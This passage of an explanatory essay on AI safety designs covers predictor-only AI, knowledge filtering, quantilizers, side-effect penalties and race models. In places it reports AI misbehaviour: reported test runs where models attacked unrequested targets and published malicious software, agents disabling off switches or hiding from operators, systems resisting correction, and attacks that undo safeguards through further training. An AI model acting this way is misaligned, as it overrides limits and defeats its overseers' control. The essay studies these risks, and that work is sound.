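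The researchers say nobody can directly compute either number in practice. They propose training many copies from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling untrained networks would help little, because hardly any would score as well as a trained predictor.

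They also give a simpler argument for readers who doubt the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, so if a guardrail based on that posterior would be safe, the real one should eventually be safe too. This argument doesn't show how much computing power is enough, or that a predictor is safe to use before its training reaches that point.

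Both arguments measure danger by what the ideal posterior predicts, rather than by what will happen. If the data contain no hint that a new chemical is explosive, even a perfect predictor may approve its use. The researchers exclude such mistakes from the guarantee, along with deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, groups of interacting predictors, and the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor. The first stage should give some protection against hostile instructions, since a message telling the system to ignore its rules would enter the data as something somebody wrote. But the researchers have not shown that this protection would be enough.

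LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but a guardrail that withholds accurate answers still makes the whole system less useful.

### Would it tell people what it knows?

*Safety from Honesty* raises and answers several objections. One is that accuracy is itself a goal, so a capable predictor might seek power to make its predictions come true. The paper replies that training on a fixed dataset never rewards this. That reply deals well with the bank example, where the incentive came from scoring the oracle on events it had influenced. It is less conclusive about goals that arise by accident inside the network, for which the paper relies instead on the claim that dangerous predictors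 are rare.

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised a harder objection in 2021, when they described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report the information it holds internally. They imagined a thief who steals a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A model that predicts everything in the vault may hold the information that the diamond is gone. But if people train it to answer questions by judging its answers by what the camera shows, it may learn to describe what they would believe, and answer that the diamond is still there.

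The Scientist AI could develop the same fault if "X is true" came to mean "a careful person would conclude X". The researchers reply that each statement has to fit a huge variety of evidence, including measurements, translations and contradictions between sources, and that the wrong meaning would explain this evidence less neatly. They admit this only partly solves the problem, since some of what a network knows may never appear in words. The reply is weakest for a superintelligence, because the two meanings would differ mainly where the system knows more than people do, so people's checks would rarely reveal the difference.

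In 2016, Christiano raised a stranger worry, that a simple explanation of all the data might involve hidden agents who make sure predictions come true until a false one would serve their purposes. The researchers reply to a similar objection that asking the system about its explanations would expose such a theory. They add that a posterior that gave hidden agents substantial probability would also give more probability to harm from them, so the system would withhold more answers. But if the posterior came to assign high probability to the agents' false predictions, the theorem could count the system as safe, because it measures danger by that same posterior.

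To be as useful as today's agents, the system might have to search for information, run programs and plan experiments. The researchers would put these abilities in separate code that people can audit, with the predictor checking each step. The resulting agent could be very useful, but the theorem doesn't cover its safety. The guarantee applies most directly when a person asks a question, reads a probability and decides for herself what to do.

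An AI that only answers questions could still be very useful. An honest estimate that a drug will fail could save years of trials. The AI could also serve as a guardrail, since that only requires judging actions that other systems propose. It would have to recognise harm in plans it could not have written, the same problem humans would face in supervising a superintelligent AI, but it would at least have nothing to gain from approving them.

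### What exists so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It lists what the first stage must do but gives no finished method for doing it. The experiment described on LawZero's research page tested existing language models, not the Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could often tell which sentence was affected. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers sometimes use during training, so a model might learn to recognise that it is in training. That bears on whether tests of today's models are reliable.

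LawZero now has much more money to build such an AI. It had raised just over US$35 million by the time of a grant reported in The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, or slightly more than C$160 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada. Germany's digitalisation minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the project an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents".

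LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable account published in November 2026. Outsiders could then measure how many harmful actions the guardrail catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, and compare it with an ordinary language model doing the same job to see whether the new kind of training makes a practical difference. A good result would be weaker evidence about the rare, coordinated failures the theorem is meant to exclude, because a test of ordinary actions might never trigger one.

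## Could an AI that acts be made safe by limiting what it knows, wants or changes?

An AI that only answers questions leaves people to do everything else. That suits a doctor with time to think, but it is little use to someone who wants a warehouse run overnight. A developer could instead let the AI act but limit it in other ways. It might handle only one kind of task, lack certain knowledge, pursue its goal less single-mindedly, or avoid changing much beyond what people asked it to.

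### Limiting the range of tasks

Developers train narrow AI for one task or a small family of tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any person and does nothing else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares such systems to ordinary software. A top chess program will predictably play chess, even though nobody can predict its moves. General systems are less predictable because nobody knows in advance what they will be able to do. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it picked up many abilities they had not planned.

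AlphaGo, like MuZero, has no way to stop people from switching it off, but people want a superintelligence for much more than games.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a large enough collection of limited systems could do nearly everything people want from a superintelligent agent. In this arrangement, which he calls comprehensive AI services, each system performs a bounded task, and one of the services is developing new services. Suppose a company wants a system that designs water pumps. Some services would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, others would build and test a pump designer, and others would monitor it in use. The pump designer would play no part in its own development and could not rewrite itself, so people could test it thoroughly and then rely on it to stay the same.

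Drexler thinks superintelligence could arise without an agent that repeatedly improves itself, which is where many people expect it to come from. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. The tools would keep getting better without any of them improving itself. Drexler also thinks these AI services could supply whatever a general agent could, so he concludes that developers would have little reason to build one.

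His favourite example is translation. The system receives a text, translates it and is finished. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and history, but training for quality and efficiency would direct all of it towards translating the text. A system whose goal ends with that text has little reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off afterwards.

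GPT-4 complicates this argument. Predicting the next piece of text also looks like a bounded task, yet a system that learned to do it well can do many other things. A translator with the knowledge Drexler describes might be similar. Its owner could probably teach it to write computer code with a little more training, because it would already have most of the necessary knowledge. Such a translator would be narrow only in how people use it, which is much easier to change than AlphaGo's narrow abilities.

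Drexler's forecast about incentives has also not held up well. The leading companies of 2026 sell general models that can act as agents, and many customers would rather hand over a whole job than arrange a dozen services to do it. He did foresee that services could help malicious people or help somebody build a dangerous agent, and he wanted more study of how to keep a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

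### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre, a physicist, says the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (the ability to act without much supervision), generality (breadth of ability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). People have all three. He wants governments to prevent machines from having all three at a level that matches or exceeds the best people.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter in the web version of Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human, sorts the remaining systems by whether they are autonomous, general or highly capable. A bot that bids in auctions acts alone but can do little else. A small language model is general but not very capable, and AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. These systems are the least worrying. Those that combine two of the properties, such as a highly capable general oracle that takes no actions, are more useful but need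 much more care. Aguirre calls all of these systems tools, but he does not mean that they are safe, since a chainsaw can also kill its owner, though the risk is of a different kind from that of keeping a pet tiger.

The analysis explains why few people worry about some very capable systems, but the three properties are not equally difficult to add. Aguirre gives 90 per cent odds that human-level agency will come from combining current models with known techniques, such as a "wrapper", a program that repeatedly feeds a model its own output and lets it use software tools. So a fairly simple program might be enough to give a highly intelligent, general oracle all three properties. The same method could not turn AlphaGo, which only plays Go, into a lawyer. A developer who wants a limit that will last should therefore restrict generality before autonomy.

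That would rule out much of what people want, so Aguirre proposes joining limited components into a larger system. The whole could be general and highly capable even though each part was much less so, and people could follow what the parts passed to one another. He adds that people must make the important decisions, and that wherever the system acts alone, there must be a credible estimate of the probability that it will fail. He hopes to get that estimate from formal proofs, but these again depend on modelling the world accurately, which is difficult. Keeping the important decisions with people also gets harder as the system gets faster. If its components exchange thousands of messages a minute, the people in charge will see a summary written by one of the components.

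Aguirre admits that curing diseases would take longer this way, and calls this a real drawback. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can still build the more powerful systems later, when they know how to do it safely, but may not be able to undo a mistake. He says almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits, but that depends on how long the wait is, since some people would die before it ended. He answers "a clear…maybe" to the question of whether society could manage even the limited tools.

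Microsoft has adopted part of this programme. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, announced a team to build systems that aim at specific problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. He said the company would put control ahead of maximum capability, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. In January 2026 Suleyman added that containment, meaning enforceable limits on what a system can do, has to come before alignment, and that alignment without limits is just "asking nicely" (NDTV Profit, *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, 2026).

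Suleyman's main example is a medical system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He says the best human doctors solve about 20 per cent. A hospital would have no reason to want the same system to run a company. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that coordinates general language models. It resembles Drexler's translator more than AlphaGo, because its narrow part is a layer on top of those general models.

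Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and carry the mental load of daily life. He may be able to limit a companion's autonomy, but a system that helps with anything a person might need has to be general, and a good one has to be intelligent. He does not explain in his essay how to make such a system domain-specific. He does acknowledge that less careful developers might move faster.

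### Limiting what it knows

A general system could still have deliberate gaps in its knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a language model that had never learned biology that might help someone make a weapon. To do this safely, they used related but fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in, such as facts about viruses and laboratory methods.

They filtered the training text in two stages:

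1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. More than 90 per cent of the documents passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier, which had learned from 198,184 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the program had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on equal amounts of filtered or unfiltered text.

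The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, when blind guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, where the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not hurt their performance on subjects other than biology.

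Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best unlearning methods. Circuit breaking trains small additions to a model that scramble its internal signals whenever it processes dangerous material.

| Test | Filtered before training | Circuit breaking after training |
|---|---|---|
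| Multiple-choice questions | Less knowledge than the unfiltered model | Slightly less knowledge still |
| Rating each answer separately | No better than chance | Slightly better than the filtered models |
| Further training on the missing biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way more than ten times sooner |
| Further training on unrelated text | No change | Knowledge soon returns |
| A passage that contains the answer | Uses the passage | Usually fails to use it |
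| Further training and a passage | Fails to resist | Fails to resist |

The fourth row shows most clearly how the methods differ. Someone with no interest in weapons can accidentally restore the circuit-broken model's knowledge of them by training it on ordinary encyclopedia articles, because circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The filtered model has to learn the material for the first time.

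A model trained on filtered data can still learn what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps of further training is not much, since their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think finding good training material would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker. The collection they used for the attack was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, and it contained only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. They also tried to strengthen the filtering by training models on false biology, but this mostly failed and often left the filtered models knowing more of the real biology.

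Two limits of the method matter more for a superintelligence. The first is that filtering seems to remove facts better than tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that a model can produce without specific knowledge. If they are right, removing stories about survival from the training text might do little to stop a system from resisting shutdown.

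Some dangerous knowledge is also necessary for useful work. A system can do accounting well without knowing how viruses spread through the air, but it can't write secure software without knowing how computers work, or give tactful advice without knowing a good deal about people. It would need that same knowledge to escape confinement. The experiment used small models that mostly had to recall facts. A much stronger system might work out a missing fact from chemistry textbooks, design an experiment to find it, or look it up.

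Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy suggested a broader handicap in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They would limit a general system's memory and computing power, and make it as slow or error-prone as a person at certain tasks. If the system took an hour to read a long report, its overseers would have that hour to think. This could make a human-level system easier to manage, but only by giving up the superhuman ability that people wanted. Somebody could also get around the limit on speed by running a thousand copies of the system.

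### Limiting how hard it tries

A maximiser chooses whichever action scores highest on its goal, even if the second-best action is almost as good and much less alarming. An obvious remedy is a satisficer, which accepts any action that is good enough. If asked for a hundred paper clips, it would accept any plan that makes a hundred.

If an AI's goal sets only a minimum number of paper clips, a plan that makes a billion will satisfy it. Adding a maximum helps less than it seems to. Suppose the system must make exactly a hundred paper clips and tries to be as sure as possible that it has. It can pursue even this modest goal without limit, because it can always gain a little more certainty by counting again with better cameras or by making sure that nobody switches it off during the count.

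Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more careful design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a maximiser that trades shares for profit even if this causes a market crash. A quantilizer would rank the actions ordinary traders might take by expected profit, keep the best fraction $q$ and choose one of those at random.

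Suppose ordinary traders are equally likely to follow any of 1,000 trading plans, and the most profitable plan would crash the market. An ordinary trader picks that plan one time in a thousand, and a maximiser picks it every time. With $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer picks at random from the ten most profitable plans, so it picks the disastrous one a tenth of the time. That is a hundred times as often as the trader, the largest increase possible at this setting.

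To see why, let $D(a)$ be the probability that an ordinary actor takes action $a$. A quantilizer drops the lower-ranked actions and scales up the others to fill the gap, so its own probability $Q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$. Now let $h(a)$ be the harm that an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h].$$

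So a quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the ordinary expected harm. Designers can use this result without defining harm or even listing the kinds that might occur, which is a great advantage over most proposals. The design is also the best possible under the rule that no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as usual, because it puts all the probability on the highest-ranked actions.

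Suppose an ordinary action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's chance is at most

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.01} = 0.0001,$$

or one in ten thousand. Over ten thousand actions these limits add up to 1, and a promise that the probability of disaster will be no more than 1 is no promise at all. If each action really carried the maximum risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. Ordinary people taking the same number of ordinary actions would have about a 1 per cent chance.

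The calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes that ordinary actions are equally safe in every situation the quantilizer reaches. If it chose an unusually profitable trade ten thousand times in a row, it could end up owning half the market. No ordinary trader has been in that position, and what people would normally do there may no longer be safe.

A designer could have the system choose a whole plan once. If ordinary plans of ten thousand steps end in disaster 1 per cent of the time, taking one at random from the better half at most doubles that to 2 per cent. But a system that only picks from the better half would be a very weak superintelligence. A quantilizer can do only what ordinary people would sometimes do. If one human plan in a million would cure a disease, $q$ has to be about a millionth before the system is likely to find it, and the guarantee then limits harm only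 to a million times the usual level.

How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. One rough substitute is to have a language model write a hundred plans and keep the one that scores best, which makes any particular plan at most a hundred times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model wrote only one. But a model heavily trained to complete tasks may not tend to write the plans a cautious person would. A related idea, favoured in the same discussion, is risk-averse AI, which would value each further gain less than the one before. Such a system might prefer a small, certain reward to a gamble on taking over.

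### Limiting what it changes

People usually want a system to do its job and leave everything else much as it was, but nobody can list everything else. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids the need for a list by measuring how much an action changes what the system could go on to achieve. Spilling paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals nobody has thought of. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation, therefore gives an agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them.

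Let $R(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. For each extra goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at that goal from then on. The agent works for the adjusted reward

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

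Suppose a robot has three extra goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and $\lambda$ is 0.67. It can reach its destination by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate will be stuck for good. That would change the three values to 4, 10 and 3, a total change of 13, so the penalty is $0.67 \times 13/30 \approx 0.29$. Taking the longer route round the crate changes only one value, from 10 to 9, for a penalty of about 0.02. The robot will go round the crate unless pushing it is worth at least 0.27 more.

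The formula counts increases in the robot's ability to pursue goals as well as decreases, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from hiding from its operators. Hiding makes the robot better able to pursue nearly every goal, since the operators can no longer switch it off.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds, each with a temptation to do something the reward did not cover. The agent could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a vase back in danger after rescuing it, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. The extra goals were random numbers with no connection to crates or people. The agents still learned to do their jobs without most of these side effects, and five random goals were enough. This surprising result suggests that a system can preserve many options people care about without knowing which ones they are.

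An earlier approach compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken in that world, so an agent could collect its reward for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt to cancel the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive.

But it creates a problem with the off switch. In that world, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and it should allow the shutdown. Suppose its one extra goal is to stay on, with later rewards discounted at $\gamma = 0.996$. If it disables the switch now, its expected reward is $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so its expected reward is 249. The penalty is only 1, although the real choice is between 250 and shutting down. The agents that learned by trial and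 error failed this test. Turner and colleagues recommend comparing what happens several steps later, and they built versions that look nine steps ahead. That should work when the consequences arrive within nine steps, but a capable agent could plan for much later ones.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult too. When it was too small, the agents caused side effects. When it was more than 1, they never reached their destination, because doing so ended the episode and brought a penalty larger than the reward. The researchers suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent does something useful. With a very capable system, one would want to be sure that the first useful thing it does is also safe.

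*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting $\lambda$ while the system runs. It also replaces the values $Q_i$ with any suitable scores, which makes the method easier to apply outside grid worlds. The resulting method guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes happen in the long run. That suits a company whose delivery robot sometimes scratches a door, but it helps little if a single bad outcome could be irrecoverable, because a long-run rate still allows some failures.

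All versions of the method share a deeper limitation because the penalty measures the system's own options. An action might ruin somebody's life without affecting anything the system could do later. A clever system might also build a second machine to do the disruptive work while keeping its own abilities the same. The tasks people most want a superintelligence for would also change a great deal. A cure for a common cancer would affect hospitals, pensions and the plans of millions of families. A penalty strong enough to prevent a catastrophe might also prevent the cure unless somebody could tell the system which large changes are welcome, which would require the system to know what people value.

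### The restricted versions of 2026

By contrast, the limited versions that Anthropic and OpenAI sold in 2026 restrict what most customers can get from a model but leave its abilities in place. Anthropic offers one model with different safeguards under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full functions.

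In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The safeguards might have blocked these attacks, but they would not have removed the model's ability to carry them out.

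Restricting access is a sensible response to customers who want to misuse a model. It lets a hospital's security team use functions that a criminal can't, and a company can tighten or relax the rules within a day. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text would take it away from everyone. As a compromise, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company train a model without that knowledge and let trusted users connect the model to a separate database that contains it.

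Rules for customers do much less to stop a system that misbehaves on its own. The breaches in the summer of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, where those rules gave no protection. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. A system that knew nothing about breaking into computers could not have done this, no matter who was using it or which safeguards were off. Filtering knowledge out of a model also protects better against theft than restricting its use, because a thief would have to supply the missing knowledge instead of getting it with the copy.

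Customers may find it hard to tell the two kinds of limit apart, since a system with either one fails to help with an attack. A skilled team can test which kind it is by trying to undo the limit. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that if a model still can't do something after determined tampering, it probably lacks the ability. An ability that comes back after a few hours of further training was there all along. For an agent that can do its own research, the team would also have to give it time and a library, because it might learn what its developers left out.

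## Would everyone choose the safer version?

A safer design protects the world only if everyone who could build the dangerous kind chooses not to. Suppose ten companies could build a superintelligence, and nine decide to sell only systems that answer questions. If the tenth releases an unrestricted agent and loses control of it, the nine companies' customers are in as much danger as everyone else, even if the limited systems are perfectly safe and very useful.

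A developer might turn down the safer version because it may be less useful, because a rival may gain by building the unrestricted kind, or because the developer does not believe the unrestricted kind is dangerous. Each reason needs a different answer. Making the safer version more useful could win over a company that worries about sales, but it would not reassure a government that expects an enemy to build the unrestricted version. A developer who sees no danger will see no reason to give up anything for safety.

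### The safety tax

The safety tax is the usefulness, speed or money that someone gives up by choosing the safer design. If the tax were zero, even a selfish developer would have no reason to refuse that design.

Some precautions are cheap. Filtering biology out of a model's training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, adds very little to the cost of training. In a post explaining changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said its safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons had come at "reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and some companies later built similar filters for questions about biological weapons.

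Other precautions may be more than any one company can manage alone. Anthropic mentions a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. RAND says meeting it is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

Taking away a system's ability to act has another drawback, because someone else has to act for it. This drawback grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes an hour, half for the AI's work and half for a person to check it before anything happens. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job still takes 33 minutes, when it would take three without the check.

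| Speed of the AI | Time with the check | Time without it | How many times longer the check makes the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 10 times faster | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 |
| 100 times faster | 30.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 101 |

The person takes half an hour in every case, but that half hour becomes a much larger share of the total time as the AI speeds up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part originally took.

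### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen uses Amdahl's law in arguing that agents will beat tool AIs like Karnofsky's, which only advise. His essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons: agents do more for the user, and they learn better.

The first argument is that people mostly want results. A driver wants to arrive and settles for directions. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a share price that will be out of date in a few microseconds. If a human accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, the program can never become more than twice as fast while she stays involved. A trading firm with faster rivals can't accept that limit.

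Gwern also doubts that the human check stays useful. His example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now mainly prepare the opening moves. A person who no longer understands an AI's decisions well enough to correct them may slow them down without making them safer.

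Neither point rules out every kind of check. In the hour-long job example, if the person checked only one job in ten, the average time with the fastest AI would fall from 30.3 minutes to 3.3. An automatic guardrail could check every action at machine speed, though people would still have to trust it. That speed is a large part of the appeal of the guardrail LawZero is building.

Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. He begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The agent should be better when acting does help.

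One way acting helps an AI is by letting it choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material breaks down, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the range every time. Ten tests will find the answer to within a degree, because $2^{10} = 1024$. With tests at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand or more.

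AlphaGo shows the same advantage on a larger scale. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became better than any person only after playing against itself, which let it try positions that weren't in those records. Gwern adds that a system that learns only from experts may be dangerous in unfamiliar situations, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so provide no examples of them.

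The second argument is a weaker objection to limited AI than the first. Most of Gwern's examples are choices a program makes while learning or calculating, such as which part of a picture to examine or how long to work on a problem. A developer could allow all of these and still sell a system that only answers questions. AlphaGo practised inside a game, where a bad move hurt nobody. A system that needed to practise running a company might have to do so in a real one, where mistakes could hurt people, because no simulation of a company is as accurate as a Go board.

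The first argument also gives people a reason to convert a tool into an agent after they have bought it. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that makes full use of its owner's resources. The most powerful resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work. Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, following its advice and reporting what happened. The owner of a safe system could therefore need only a small change to make it unsafe, and would notice the restriction's drawbacks every day.

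### What customers have chosen

The market has mostly moved as Gwern expected. According to Anthropic's post, large language models were essentially chat programs when the company wrote its first safety policy in September 2023. By February 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, use a computer and carry out multi-step tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that agents make business sense and users want them.

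But narrow systems have also done well. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, takes no actions, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Gwern's own examples of successful agents include trading programs and AlphaGo, which act without waiting for a person but do only one kind of task. His argument is about autonomy, so it is not a reason for a trading firm to want software that also knows about viruses.

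So far, specialised systems like the services Drexler proposed seem to do best where a task has a clear measure of success and plenty of data. Office work has neither, and one general model can do a little of everything. This is a problem for anyone relying on market forces alone to favour limited AI, because the general systems that can act are also the ones that most need control.

Gwern accepts that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the spread of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

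### When the safer product is the better one

Some safety measures are profitable because customers don't want a product that harms them. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of technological races, argues that developers will need to make their systems safe in at least some respects if they are to work well in the real world. Trading firms, for example, have a strong financial reason to avoid software failures. Knight Capital, a trading firm that Gwern mentions, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software went wrong.

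In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Fixing this would make the product both safer and better, since a customer who asks an agent to tidy one folder does not want it to reorganise the whole computer.

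Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a reputation for safety also helps with hiring. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies soon become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect.

This reply works best for failures that customers can see and that happen often enough to affect sales, and badly for a rare disaster that mostly hurts people other than the customers. A system that behaved perfectly until it was powerful enough to resist correction would look like the most reliable product on the market, and its maker would have no commercial reason to look for the fault. Even where reliability sells, customers may want an agent that makes fewer mistakes rather than one with less power to act.

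### A model of the race

Even a developer that would accept the safety tax if its rivals did may refuse to accept it alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this situation, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

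A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth $se$, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost are equal when

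$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or when the teams are already completely safe, if this formula gives more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and $\mu = 2$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the world faces a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Every team would be better off if they were all more careful, but each would then gain by being slightly less careful than the others.

If each team knows its own capability $x$ but nobody else's, it chooses

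$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1},$$

again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

At that point the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to take more risk to catch up. A leader can be careful without losing its lead only if it is far ahead.

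With $\mu = 2$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to cut corners and a leader that knows a rival is close has more reason to hurry. More teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own strength. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With $\mu = 4$ and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams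 to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

### Which assumptions produce the danger

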